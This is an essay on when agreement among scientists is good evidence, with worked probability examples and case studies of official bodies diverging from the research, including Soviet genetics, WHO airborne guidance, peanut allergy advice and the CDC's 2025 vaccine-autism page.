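Stories of lone geniuses whom the establishment mocked make scientific failure seem common. In the Slate Star Codex post *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, Alexander checked the first ten names on a popular list of such geniuses. The list is alphabetical, so those ten are probably fairly typical of it.

Two of the ten fitted the story. Scientists ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas about plasma in space for thirty years, and geologists spent decades scorning J Harlen Bretz for saying that an enormous flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington. Alexander gave two others half a point each, for a total of three out of ten. The rest had a much easier time than the list claimed. Svante Arrhenius, for example, barely passed his degree with a thesis on charged atoms, but the eminent chemist Wilhelm Ostwald travelled to Uppsala to try to recruit him,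 and Arrhenius won a Nobel Prize within about twenty years.

For a list of mavericks who were later vindicated, Alexander estimates that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. The list can't be used to estimate how often the consensus is wrong, because it omits everyone who challenged a consensus and was mistaken. It also omits people who were right but haven't been vindicated yet, so the true average wait may be longer. Still, although the list was compiled to embarrass scientists, it mostly shows them accepting good evidence within a working lifetime.

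### When is agreement evidence?

Vickers concedes, according to Alai, that scientists may adopt a view because others hold it, and he ultimately defends his rule by its track record instead of explaining why it works. Alai objects that a good record is weak support if a 95% consensus could also arise for social reasons. Philosophers have offered several accounts of when a consensus reflects more than social causes.

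Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. If they would accept a claim just as readily when it is false, each follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a million followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word. But followers can add evidence without working everything out for themselves. If each of ten followers would independently catch 10% of the guru's errors, their agreement has a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.9, the same as the silence of the ten rivals in the earlier example. Scientists who rely on their colleagues but would sometimes notice a mistake add evidence in the same way.

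Boaz Miller thinks scientists might agree because of knowledge, luck or a shared interest, and that knowledge is the likely explanation when three conditions hold. First, the people who agree must mean the same thing by their words and share basic standards of evidence. Second, the evidence must appear to come from several kinds of investigation. Third, the group must be socially diverse, so that no single interest or prejudice could account for its opinion. The agreement about the serotonin gene fails the second condition, since nearly all of the supporting studies had the same weakness. In Kuykendall's example, a consensus that second-hand smoke is harmless fails the third because all the researchers who share it work for tobacco companies.

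Finnur Dellsén argues that a consensus with a little dissent can be stronger evidence than complete agreement, because the dissent suggests that the experts are thinking for themselves and feel free to disagree. A simple model supports this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a field of 100 experts is a herd, in which everybody repeats the opinion of a leader who is right 60% of the time. Otherwise the experts judge independently, each has a 97% chance of accepting a true claim, and they almost never come close to a consensus on a false one.

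Starting from even odds, a vote of 100 to 0 raises the probability that the claim is true only to 72%, because independent experts would be unanimous just 5% of the time, while experts who follow the herd always would be. A vote of 97 to 3 raises it to nearly 100%. The single failed replication made the two earlier successes more believable for the same reason. Real conformity is never so complete, and some dissenters are cranks or have a financial interest, so the effect in practice must be much smaller. But it still means that a few critics are no reason to distrust a consensus, and that unanimity is rather weak evidence in a field that punishes disagreement.

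### Asking the scientists

Applying Vickers's rule requires a percentage, and until recently there was no good way to get one. Alexander describes how easily an outsider can misjudge whether a consensus exists. He thought he was defying one when he doubted the implicit association test, a popular measure of unconscious prejudice, but pooled analyses had been casting doubt on it since 2009. The impression of a consensus came partly from journalism.

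In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues tried asking scientists directly. In June 2023 they emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, asking how far they agreed that scientists had shown beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. The survey took about ten seconds to complete. About a third replied, a high rate for this sort of survey, and 93.2% of the 6,807 respondents agreed.

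Agreement with one of the safest claims in medicine thus fell short of 95%, partly because of the wording. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research body, only 78% agreed. When the team asked again, in Spanish, whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes the disease, 142 of the 143 people who replied said yes. Some Argentine scientists may have found "beyond reasonable doubt" an awkward phrase, or suspected a philosophical trick because a philosopher had invited them. Miller's first condition applies here, because people who seem to disagree may only be answering different questions.

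Vickers and colleagues list other sources of noise, including mischievous answers and scientists who hold on principle that nothing is beyond doubt. They now recommend using 93% as a baseline for this method and comparing later results with it, instead of asking whether a claim passes a fixed threshold. That seems sensible, but it means that nobody can tell directly from a poll whether a claim meets the 95% threshold in Vickers's rule.

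The survey may also overstate agreement because some scientists didn't reply. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 respondents, which implies that only about 89% of the later ones agreed. If the scientists who never replied resemble the late respondents, agreement among everyone invited would be about 91%.

Physicists agreed at almost the same rate as everyone else, 93.5%. Few of them can have examined the evidence about the virus, so they were presumably relying on biologists and doctors. By Goldman's argument, their votes add little. A poll of a whole profession measures how well known a consensus is better than it measures the strength of the evidence, for which the specialists' answers matter most.

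The percentage of scientists who accept a theory is much more informative than a list of names. The Discovery Institute, which opposes the theory of evolution, has collected more than 1,000 signatures from dissenting scientists, but it counts computer scientists, surgeons and engineers among them. By that definition there are at least ten million scientists, so 1,000 dissenters would be compatible with 99.99% agreement.

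The survey has since grown into a permanent network, C-SCOPE, based at Durham University. More than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part between 2024 and 2027. Repeated polls could eventually solve the problem of hindsight by recording what share of scientists accepted a claim before anyone knew whether it would last.

### Who belongs to the community?

Counting opinions requires deciding whose opinions count, and critics of Oreskes argued in 2023 that her account offers no fair way to do this. Their main example is a pair of rival statements from the autumn of 2020. The Great Barrington Declaration, by three scientists from Oxford, Stanford and Harvard, opposed lockdowns and proposed protecting mainly the elderly. The John Snow Memorandum, published in *The Lancet*, called that idea dangerous and presented its own position as the scientific consensus.

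In a 2021 preface to her book, Oreskes called the scientists behind the Declaration "anti-experts" and pointed out that a free-market institute had hosted the meeting where they wrote it. Her critics reply that these were senior researchers who had published in peer-reviewed journals and expressed similar views before the meeting. By her own tests of expertise, they belonged to the community, so there was no consensus unless experts can be excluded for dissenting, a rule that could make any group unanimous.

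The critics are right about this case. Specialists were disagreeing in print about a disease less than a year old, partly over how to weigh infections against closed schools, which can't be settled by virology. The critics also say that basing an account on community means giving up the appeal to reality. That seems unfair to Oreskes, who puts engagement with the world first, but she offers no clear rule for telling legitimate dissenters from illegitimate ones.

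Their objection is much weaker against trusting a nearly unanimous consensus. Neither petition came close to meeting Vickers's standard, so a reader who applied it in 2020 would have concluded that the matter was open. Researchers can avoid biased membership by deciding who counts before asking what they think, as the 2023 survey did by listing the academic staff of science departments before emailing them.

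### A default prior for a consensus

About 99% is a reasonable starting probability that a specific, cautiously worded claim is true when nearly all specialists in a large and varied field call it a fact. Critics have searched for a clear failure among what must be hundreds of such claims. The figure is still a judgement rather than a measurement, and it leaves some room for failures that hindsight has hidden. The probability should be higher when people can check the claim independently, as they now can with continental drift by tracking the continents with GPS. It should be lower for a claim about what ultimately lies behind the observations, the kind that failed in Laudan's examples, and lower again if the supporting studies all used one method.

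New evidence still matters when the prior is 99%. One surprising study with a likelihood ratio of 16 against the consensus, the earlier figure for a well-powered positive result, would lower the probability that the consensus is right to 86%. In most real cases that drop is too large, because of publication bias. With the earlier example's bias-adjusted ratio of 2.7, the probability would fall to about 97%. Three such studies from separate laboratories would lower it to about 83%, and by then specialists would probably be debating the consensus openly.

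## How well have official bodies done by comparison?

People usually learn what specialists think from a health agency, a ministry or a professional association, and they rely on it to report the evidence accurately and promptly. These bodies employ many good scientists, but they also have duties that researchers don't, and those duties can lead them to make statements that depart from the evidence.

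### Why official positions differ from the evidence

Researchers in a field can disagree, but an agency normally has to issue one opinion. If half of a health ministry's staff told a town to boil its water and the other half said not to bother, people would fall ill. But a single message doesn't convey the agency's doubts, and officials often print the same leaflet whether they are 60% or 99% sure.

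Agencies also have to act before anyone has proof. A scientist can suspend judgement about a new drug, while a regulator who postpones a decision has decided that patients will go without it for now. Acting on a low probability can be sensible, because a precaution is worth taking whenever

$$\text{probability of harm} \times \text{size of the harm prevented} > \text{cost of the precaution}$$

Suppose a food additive has a 5% chance of causing an illness that would cost a country $1 billion, and a ban would cost $10 million. The ban's expected saving is $50 million, so it is a good decision even though the additive is probably harmless. Someone who concludes from the ban that the additive probably causes the illness has mistaken a precaution for a finding. Officials encourage this mistake when they present a precaution as an established fact to get people to comply.

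Most agencies answer to politicians, who have a right to decide how much the public should pay to prevent a death. Politicians have no special competence to decide whether an additive causes an illness, but a minister who can dismiss an agency's scientists can influence what the agency says about it. If that influence means the agency would make the same statement whatever the studies found, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way.

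Finally, agencies are reluctant to reverse themselves. Some of this reluctance is useful, since doctors and manufacturers need time to adapt to new advice, but officials also want to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. If an agency adopted a position once it was 70% probable and dropped it only when the probability fell below 20%, people who heard the position ten years later couldn't tell whether the current evidence made it 90% probable or 25%. Scientists hate admitting mistakes too, but their rivals can publish the opposite view without their permission, while an agency's internal critics can't issue a competing statement in its name.

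### Soviet genetics

The most extreme case of political control is the Soviet Union's rejection of genetics. By 1933, when Thomas Hunt Morgan won a Nobel Prize for showing that chromosomes carry heredity, geneticists around the world agreed that genes exist. Soviet geneticists were among the best, and one of them, Nikolai Vavilov, had built one of the world's largest seed collections.

The agronomist Trofim Lysenko became famous in the late 1920s for chilling damp seeds so that farmers could sow winter wheat in spring. Chilling does change when such wheat flowers, but Lysenko promised much larger harvests than careful trials supported, and claimed that treatments like this could permanently alter a plant's heredity. The government badly needed more grain, and by 1935 Stalin was publicly praising him. The police arrested the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.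 In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Universities then stopped teaching genetics, and many biologists lost their jobs.

The historian Kirill Rossianov found that Stalin edited Lysenko's speech himself. Next to a claim that every science reflects the interests of a social class, Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" and asked about mathematics. He seems not to have accepted all the arguments for the doctrine he imposed.

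The geneticists were right, but the official position lasted until Nikita Khrushchev, another supporter of Lysenko, fell from power in October 1964. That was about 16 years after the ban and almost 30 years after Stalin publicly praised Lysenko. Meanwhile, biologists elsewhere showed that genes are made of DNA and worked out its structure. Within the Soviet Union, some of the most effective criticism came from physicists, who were safer because the state needed them to develop weapons.

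### Is COVID-19 airborne?

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne". It said the virus spreads mainly in droplets from coughing, sneezing or speaking, which soon fall to the ground. It advised people to stay a metre apart and wash their hands. If the virus also floats in the air, a metre isn't enough in a stuffy room, and ventilation and better masks matter much more.

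Researchers had not reached a consensus. Most specialists in hospital infection favoured droplets, because people in close contact with a patient were most likely to catch the disease and because it seemed much less contagious than measles. Scientists who study airborne particles replied that floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out. A higher risk from close contact was therefore about as likely under either theory, so it was poor evidence for droplets. These scientists also disputed the rule that only particles smaller than five micrometres stay in the air, since much larger ones can float long enough for somebody to inhale them.

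Outbreaks soon supported the case for airborne spread. After a choir practice in Washington State on 10 March 2020, 53 of the 61 people present had confirmed or probable COVID-19, and investigators traced the outbreak to one singer with symptoms. That July, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. Days later the WHO conceded that it couldn't rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It described infection by inhaled particles more clearly in spring 2021 and used the word "airborne" in its public guidance that December, 21 months after denying that COVID-19 was airborne.

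The dispute was partly about words, because hospital specialists used "airborne" only for diseases, such as measles, that spread over long distances. In April 2024 the WHO published new terminology, agreed with several national health agencies, that defines airborne transmission as inhaling infectious particles of any size at any distance.

The critics were right. Although the WHO wasn't contradicting a scientific consensus in March 2020, it was wrong to state as fact what the evidence supported only as a guess. The need to act before proof doesn't excuse this, because opening a window is so easy that even a 10% chance of airborne spread would have justified advising it. Officials had a practical reason for caution, because many hospitals' rules would have required scarce respirators for staff treating an airborne disease. That justified planning how to ration respirators, but it had no bearing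 on how the virus spreads. Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, said in 2022 that the organisation should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

### Peanuts for babies

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional association of American children's doctors, advised that children at high risk of allergies should not eat peanuts before the age of three. British government advisers had issued similar guidance two years earlier. No trial had tested whether avoiding peanuts prevents an allergy to them, though the idea seemed reasonable. Telephone surveys suggested that the share of American children with a peanut allergy rose from 0.4% in 1997 to 1.4% in 2008. The rise began before the Academy's advice, so the advice can't have been the only cause.

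The Academy withdrew the recommendation in 2008 after finding no convincing evidence that delay helps. That year, researchers reported that 1.85% of Jewish schoolchildren in Britain were allergic to peanuts, compared with 0.17% in Israel, where babies commonly eat a peanut snack. The two groups had similar ancestry but could have differed in other ways, so the researchers ran a trial called LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy).

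The LEAP trial assigned 640 babies with severe eczema, egg allergy or both either to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it until they were five. In 2015 the team reported that 17.2% of the avoiders had become allergic to peanut, compared with 3.2% of the eaters. An official American panel recommended early peanuts for high-risk babies in 2017. A Scandinavian trial of nearly 2,400 babies, published in 2022, also found less food allergy among those who tried peanut and other common allergens early.

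Allergy rates since then are encouraging but less conclusive. A 2025 study of American medical records found that peanut allergy diagnoses in children under three were 43% lower after the 2017 advice than before LEAP. In Australia, which changed its advice in 2016, researchers who tested infants directly found that the rate fell from 3.1% to 2.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither study can separate the effect of the advice from other changes over the same period.

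The Academy took eight years to withdraw advice that was probably harmful, and American parents waited 17 years for the opposite advice. But in 2000 there was no scientific consensus for it to defy. It had to say something to worried parents, and it assumed that avoiding peanuts would do no harm beyond inconvenience. If it had called the advice a guess, researchers might have tested it sooner.

### The page on vaccines and autism

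In November 2025 the main US federal public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), abandoned a position that the research supported. Its website had said that studies show no link between vaccines and autism and that nobody had found a link with any vaccine ingredient, according to the earlier wording published by Good Morning America. On 19 November the agency replaced the page. In *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC now states that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies haven't ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it.

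Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist who had become health secretary earlier that year, directed the agency to make the change, as ABC 17 News reported. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* cites former CDC leaders and current officials who said career staff had no part in the change and didn't know about it. Daniel Jernigan, who had resigned from the CDC that August, told reporters that Kennedy seemed to be moving to "decision-based evidence making", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

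Researchers were nearly unanimous. The fear began with a 1998 report on twelve children, which the journal later retracted because of misconduct. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, independent researchers in seven countries have since carried out more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people and found no link. The Academy also gave the peanut advice, so its reputation alone shouldn't settle the matter. But it had no trial to draw on when it gave that advice in 2000, and this time it was summarising dozens of studies that its critics can examine.

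The new page does make one fair point. The evidence is strongest for the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), and researchers haven't tested every infant vaccine separately. Official reviews in 2012 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Scientists have instead tested proposed causes that several vaccines share, including a mercury preservative, aluminium, and the number of proteins and sugars in vaccines. They found no link between autism and any of these. So someone could reasonably be a little less certain about a particular infant vaccine than about MMR, but the page goes much further.

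It does so by setting a standard no study can meet. Suppose researchers follow 2.5 million children, a tenth of them unvaccinated, in a country where 3.2% of children have autism. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 3.2% to 3.3%. It can't rule out an increase to 3.201%, and neither could a study ten times as large. By this standard, nobody could say that anything does *not* cause autism.

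The page applies a much lower standard to evidence for a link. It cites a Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, which found no association with autism among more than 1.2 million children. But the page highlights a result from the study's supplement, in which, among children born in certain years, one autism-related diagnosis was 67% more common for each extra milligram of aluminium. The editor of the journal that published the study pointed out that the study's secondary analyses made over 540 comparisons. If aluminium had no effect, about 27 of those (5%) would probably be statistically significant by chance.

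The CDC has since edited the page without correcting it. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" had stayed on the page with an asterisk because Senator Bill Cassidy had made keeping such statements a condition of supporting Kennedy's appointment. In July 2026 the CDC changed the note beneath the heading to say that scientists haven't identified the root causes of autism, and Cassidy then agreed to support the president's nominee to run the agency. According to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*, the revised page still cited a 2010 study of hepatitis B vaccine that its publisher had retracted in May. In early September, almost ten months after the original change, the page still called the heading's claim "not an evidence-based claim".

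The dispute has also moved into policy. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the administration's main changes to vaccine policy, according to CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026). In August President Trump signed an order to reduce childhood vaccinations and publicly blamed the shots for rising autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that more than a year of research under Kennedy had produced no evidence of a link. Helen Tager-Flusberg, a psychologist who leads a coalition of autism scientists, called the research "the most closed project that I've ever heard of".

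Meanwhile, researchers elsewhere have kept testing the claim openly. Dolan (2026), in *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link*, describes a new study in which children who received the MMR vaccine before age two were no more likely to develop autism. The team, led by Todd Burstain of UW Medicine, tried to address a weakness of earlier work, which is that parents who notice early signs of autism may delay vaccination.

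The CDC's statement was more reliable in October 2025 than a month later, although the agency's name and legal authority were the same. Both edits followed political events, and the largest study of aluminium that the new page cites had found no link. The rewording is therefore evidence about who runs the agency, and almost no evidence about whether vaccines cause autism. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many American paediatricians feel they can no longer send families to the CDC for trustworthy information, and that some are writing their own.

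Official data can also become less informative. In October 2026 the health department proposed paying doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries to a national database, according to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*. Payment may bring in some real cases that doctors used to ignore. But it would also increase reports even if vaccines were as safe as before, so a rise would be weak evidence of harm.

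### When officials got it right

American officials did much better with thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Doctors in many countries prescribed it to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had just joined the agency.

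Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, although the company complained to her superiors. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who took the drug, and asked whether it might also harm a foetus. Late that year, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects. More than 10,000 affected children were born worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had distributed the drug to doctors for what it called trials.

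No researcher had shown in 1960 that thalidomide causes birth defects, so the FDA wasn't following a scientific consensus. It was right because one official refused to accept a company's assurances without good data, which is organised scepticism inside an agency. Authorities in other countries had allowed the drug to be sold, so the case doesn't show that officials are generally cautious. The example also favours regulators that withhold approval. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that American patients were waiting years longer than British ones for useful new drugs, and the people harmed by such delays are much harder to identify than the children thalidomide injured.

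Climate projections are a better test because an official body published numbers that anyone could check later. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, projected that the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued to grow unchecked, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C. Over the next three decades the world warmed by about 0.2°C per decade, at the bottom of that range, partly because greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate grew less than the scenario assumed. The panel's second report, in 1995, projected too little warming.

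Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the panel's first four reports. Ten matched the temperatures that followed, and 14 did once the team corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences. This is a strong record, and climate researchers share the credit, because the panel mainly summarises their work and hundreds of them write and review its reports. Government delegates approve the summaries line by line, but this political control doesn't seem to have pushed the temperature projections consistently up or down.

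The panel has also made a notorious mistake. In its 2007 report, it claimed that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from a campaign group's report and had no sound scientific basis. Glacier specialists objected, and the panel withdrew the claim in January 2010.

### How often is standard practice wrong?

We can't estimate how often official bodies are wrong from these cases alone. People remember Lysenko and thalidomide because they were extraordinary, and few people write about the thousands of correct statements about drinking water. To estimate a failure rate, researchers have to count the successes as well.

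In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse, a result they call a medical reversal. Another 138 (38%) upheld the practice, and 79 (22%) were inconclusive. In a typical reversal, which the journal published in 2002, surgeons operated on some patients with arthritic knees and only made incisions in others. Both groups reported similar pain afterwards.

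Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) extended the search to two more leading journals and later years. They found 396 reversals among just over 3,000 randomised trials, or about 13%. This is much lower than 40% mainly because the 3,000 include trials of new treatments, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

The 40% figure from the 2013 study applies only to the practices that were tested, not to standard medicine as a whole. Researchers rarely spend millions of dollars testing a practice unless they have reason to doubt it, and nobody runs trials of whether to set a broken leg. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results. This selection can have a large effect. Among the tested practices with conclusive results, 51% failed. The table shows what share of all practices would have to be unsound to produce that figure, if unsound practices are more likely to be tested and published.

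| How much likelier an unsound practice is to appear in the sample | Share of all practices that are unsound |
|---|---|
| equally likely | 51% |
| twice as likely | 35% |
| four times as likely | 21% |
| ten times as likely | 10% |

The bias could run the other way if doctors avoid testing the practices that earn them the most money, but doubt probably has more influence on which practices get tested. Many of these practices were also doctors' habits, not official positions. Many began with small or badly designed published studies, so a reversal is often a failure of early science that officials and doctors passed on.

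Mark Neuman and colleagues (2014) came closer to measuring how official advice holds up. They took 619 of the strongest recommendations in the guidelines of two American heart associations and checked what happened to each in the next edition. The associations kept 80%, weakened or reversed 9%, and dropped 11% without replacing them. They kept about 90% of the recommendations based on several randomised trials, but only 74% of those based on a single trial or on observational studies. So even within one set of official advice, reliability seems to depend on the research behind it. But the associations themselves decided which recommendations to keep, and a recommendation can survive because it is right or because nobody has tested it again.

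### A fairer comparison

Nobody appears to have compared official positions with scientific consensus on a representative set of questions. Researchers could adapt the test of claims from old reference books by randomly sampling claims that many agencies published in a year such as 2000. Specialists who didn't know how the claims had turned out would judge what their field thought at the time. A separate panel, which hadn't seen the agencies' positions or the field's, would decide from later evidence what was true.

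Only disagreements between an agency and the specialists would show which is more reliable, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on about 5% of claims, researchers would need about 1,000 claims to find 50 disagreements. Suppose the specialists were right in 35 of those and the agencies in 15. If the two were equally reliable, a result that favourable to the specialists would occur less than 1% of the time.

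A study like this should also record when each side corrected its errors and how certain it had claimed to be. The official bodies might have scored much better on peanuts and airborne spread if they had attached honest probabilities to their advice. And the study should record any change of government or leadership shortly before an agency changed its position. If the agencies' errors cluster after such changes, readers could keep trusting most official statements and be suspicious only of those revised soon after a new government or leader takes over.

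## What can people go by when they cannot check a claim themselves?

To tell whether an agency has departed from the specialists' view, readers first have to find out what that view is. Some organisations have spent a lot of money making that difficult. Tobacco companies are the best-documented example, and much of the material they used was genuine research.

### How cigarette makers promoted doubt

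In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, doctors at a New York cancer hospital showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes the industry's response, drawing on a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, and in December 1953 they agreed to fight science with science. In 1954 they appointed a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. That year the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others.

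Tobacco companies publicly questioned whether smoking caused disease, although their own research had already linked the two, as documents released in lawsuits in the 1990s confirmed. This was manufactured doubt, meaning doubt spread by a party with an interest in delaying agreement, regardless of the evidence. The companies would have expressed doubt whether or not smoking was dangerous, so their doubt had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and was no reason to think cigarettes were safe.

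The studies the tobacco companies publicised are harder to dismiss. Some came from independent scientists whose results happened to suit the industry. The companies paid for others and published the ones they liked. In an Undark interview, *Why Trust in Science Is Critical*, Oreskes says that industry-funded research was much less likely than independent research to find that tobacco causes disease.

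### Misleading people with real results

Weatherall and colleagues built a model to test whether this strategy could work even if nobody faked anything. It extends Zollman's model, in which medical researchers compare an old treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that is slightly better. Their version adds policymakers, who run no tests, start out sceptical of the new treatment and revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule as they hear from some of the scientists. It also adds a propagandist, who sees every result and sends the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

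In many versions of the model, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

Suppose, for example, that the new treatment works 55% of the time, and 20 scientists each try it on ten patients per round. The policymakers think its success rate is either 55% or 45%, so each success multiplies their odds that it is better by 55/45, or about 1.2, and each failure divides them by the same amount. On average, a scientist gets one more success than failure per round. But about a quarter of the scientists get more failures than successes, by an average of three. Together, they have about 16 surplus failures, and the propagandist passes on all of them.

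A policymaker who listens to ten of the scientists hears of ten surplus successes from them and 16 surplus failures from the propagandist, so the odds fall by a factor of about three every round. To keep the odds from falling, the policymaker would have to listen to 16 of the 20 scientists. But the policymaker hears some of the bad results twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. A policymaker who noticed the repeats would need to listen to only nine scientists.

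Larger studies offer better protection. If each scientist treats 100 patients per round instead of ten, the propagandist still finds only about 16 surplus failures, because large studies rarely give misleading results. Each scientist now contributes ten surplus successes, so listening to two of them is enough to outweigh the propagandist. Adding more scientists doesn't help policymakers who listen to the same number as before, because the extra scientists also produce more bad results for the propagandist to share.

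A propagandist who wants a new treatment to look worse than the old one is better off funding many tiny studies than one large one. In a single study of 1,000 patients, the new treatment has less than a one in 1,000 chance of appearing worse. With 1,000 studies of one patient each, the propagandist can publish the roughly 450 failures and withhold the roughly 550 successes.

Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to when they try to be balanced, as American regulators required of broadcasters covering controversial topics from 1949 to 1987. Suppose a journalist picks one favourable and one unfavourable result at random to report each round. In the example with ten patients per study, the audience gets only about a fortieth of the evidence for the new treatment that all 20 results would provide.

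The model's policymakers are rather naive, because they treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample. Real readers can discount a source with a stake in the outcome, and the committee's name included the words "Tobacco Industry". The model also can't show how much the campaign delayed action on smoking, since many doctors and legislators smoked and the companies gave money to politicians, which could also have delayed it. But it does show that a reader has to ask who chose the studies as well as whether each one is genuine. Readers should prefer a review that tried to find all the studies.

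### Gold Standard Science

Governments can also use the language of scientific scepticism. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on what it calls Gold Standard Science. Federal Register's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025) gives the text, which lists nine norms. Science should be:

1. reproducible
2. transparent
3. open about error and uncertainty
4. collaborative and interdisciplinary
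5. sceptical of its own findings and assumptions
6. designed so that hypotheses can be proved false
7. subject to unbiased peer review
8. willing to treat negative results as positive outcomes
9. free of conflicts of interest

Much of this list resembles Merton's norms of science. The order also requires agencies to publish the data and models behind their most influential claims, with exceptions for matters such as security and confidential business information.

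The administration justifies the order by arguing that agencies had used science badly. In its strongest example, the fisheries service relied on a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale that the service itself believed was "very likely" wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the resulting ruling, which could have closed Maine's lobster fishery. The order also says that the CDC let a teachers' union edit its guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic, and that agencies relied on a climate scenario with implausibly high coal use. *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a pro-business think tank, praises the order and points out that it tells agencies to protect employees who hold dissenting scientific opinions.

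Critics have questioned both the order's account of the problem and its proposed solution. The order opens with the claim that confidence in scientists has fallen significantly over five years. FABBS, an association of behavioural science societies, replied in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that trust was still below its pre-pandemic level but had recently begun to recover.

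A more serious objection is that a political appointee would normally oversee how the norms are applied. Each agency's head chooses a "senior appointee" to oversee the process for judging alleged violations. This official can have scientific information corrected and refer employees for discipline. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up the process but doesn't have to. The order allows no other process for judging violations unless the law requires one, and it gives outsiders no right to enforce the order in court.

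The order requires agencies to weigh all the relevant evidence and describe results accurately, but the CDC's page on vaccines and autism picked out one result from the Danish aluminium study, which had found no link. Under the order, someone chosen by the head of the agency decides whether that breaks the rules. An appointee who found violations only in claims the administration disliked would be applying norms of science, but the public could not use the verdicts to judge which claims were true.

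The norms also leave a lot to interpretation. The order doesn't define "reproducible", so an official who wanted to reject a finding could choose a definition it fails. *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) plan for carrying out the order, uses the word to mean that several different methods give consistent results. SCORE uses it to mean that the same data and analysis give the same result, which is a much easier test.

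Some of what has followed looks useful. The New York Times (2026) reported that the NIH planned to pay for replications of key ideas, provide tools for sharing data and code, and start a journal for replications. Jeremy Berg, a former NIH institute director, called the plans "painfully naïve." He said they would need expensive, long-term commitments and wouldn't by themselves make universities reward replication.

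Other changes have given political appointees more control over research. Graham (2026) reported in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* that the Environmental Protection Agency had replaced its independent research office with a unit inside its administrator's own office. Krieger (2026) criticised in *Three Looming Executive Branch Threats to Science for the Public Good* a proposed rule that would let appointees decide all federal grants and cancel them at will, whether or not they know the subject. The rule could influence which studies are done as well as how agencies describe them.

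### Criteria for judging a source

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that ordinary people can judge scientific testimony without judging the science. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she proposes criteria that cover three qualities and that someone with a high school education and an internet connection could apply.

- **Expertise.** Anderson ranks people on a scale from laypeople up to leaders of the field. Their word should count for much more once they regularly publish research on the subject in question. A doctorate in another science counts for little.
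- **Honesty.** Warning signs include money from a party with a stake in the answer, earlier dishonesty, selective use of data and misrepresentation of opponents.
- **Responsiveness to criticism.** People fail this test if they hide their data or methods, take their case to the press before presenting it to experts, or keep repeating a claim after a public refutation without answering it. Promoting or associating with crackpot theories also counts against them.

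Anderson illustrates the third quality with someone who denies evolution and says that no fossils show one species changing into another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier simply repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

After judging individuals, a layperson should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson recommends looking at reviews of the research, surveys of specialists and statements from bodies such as national academies. If there isn't a consensus, she advises laypeople to suspend judgement.

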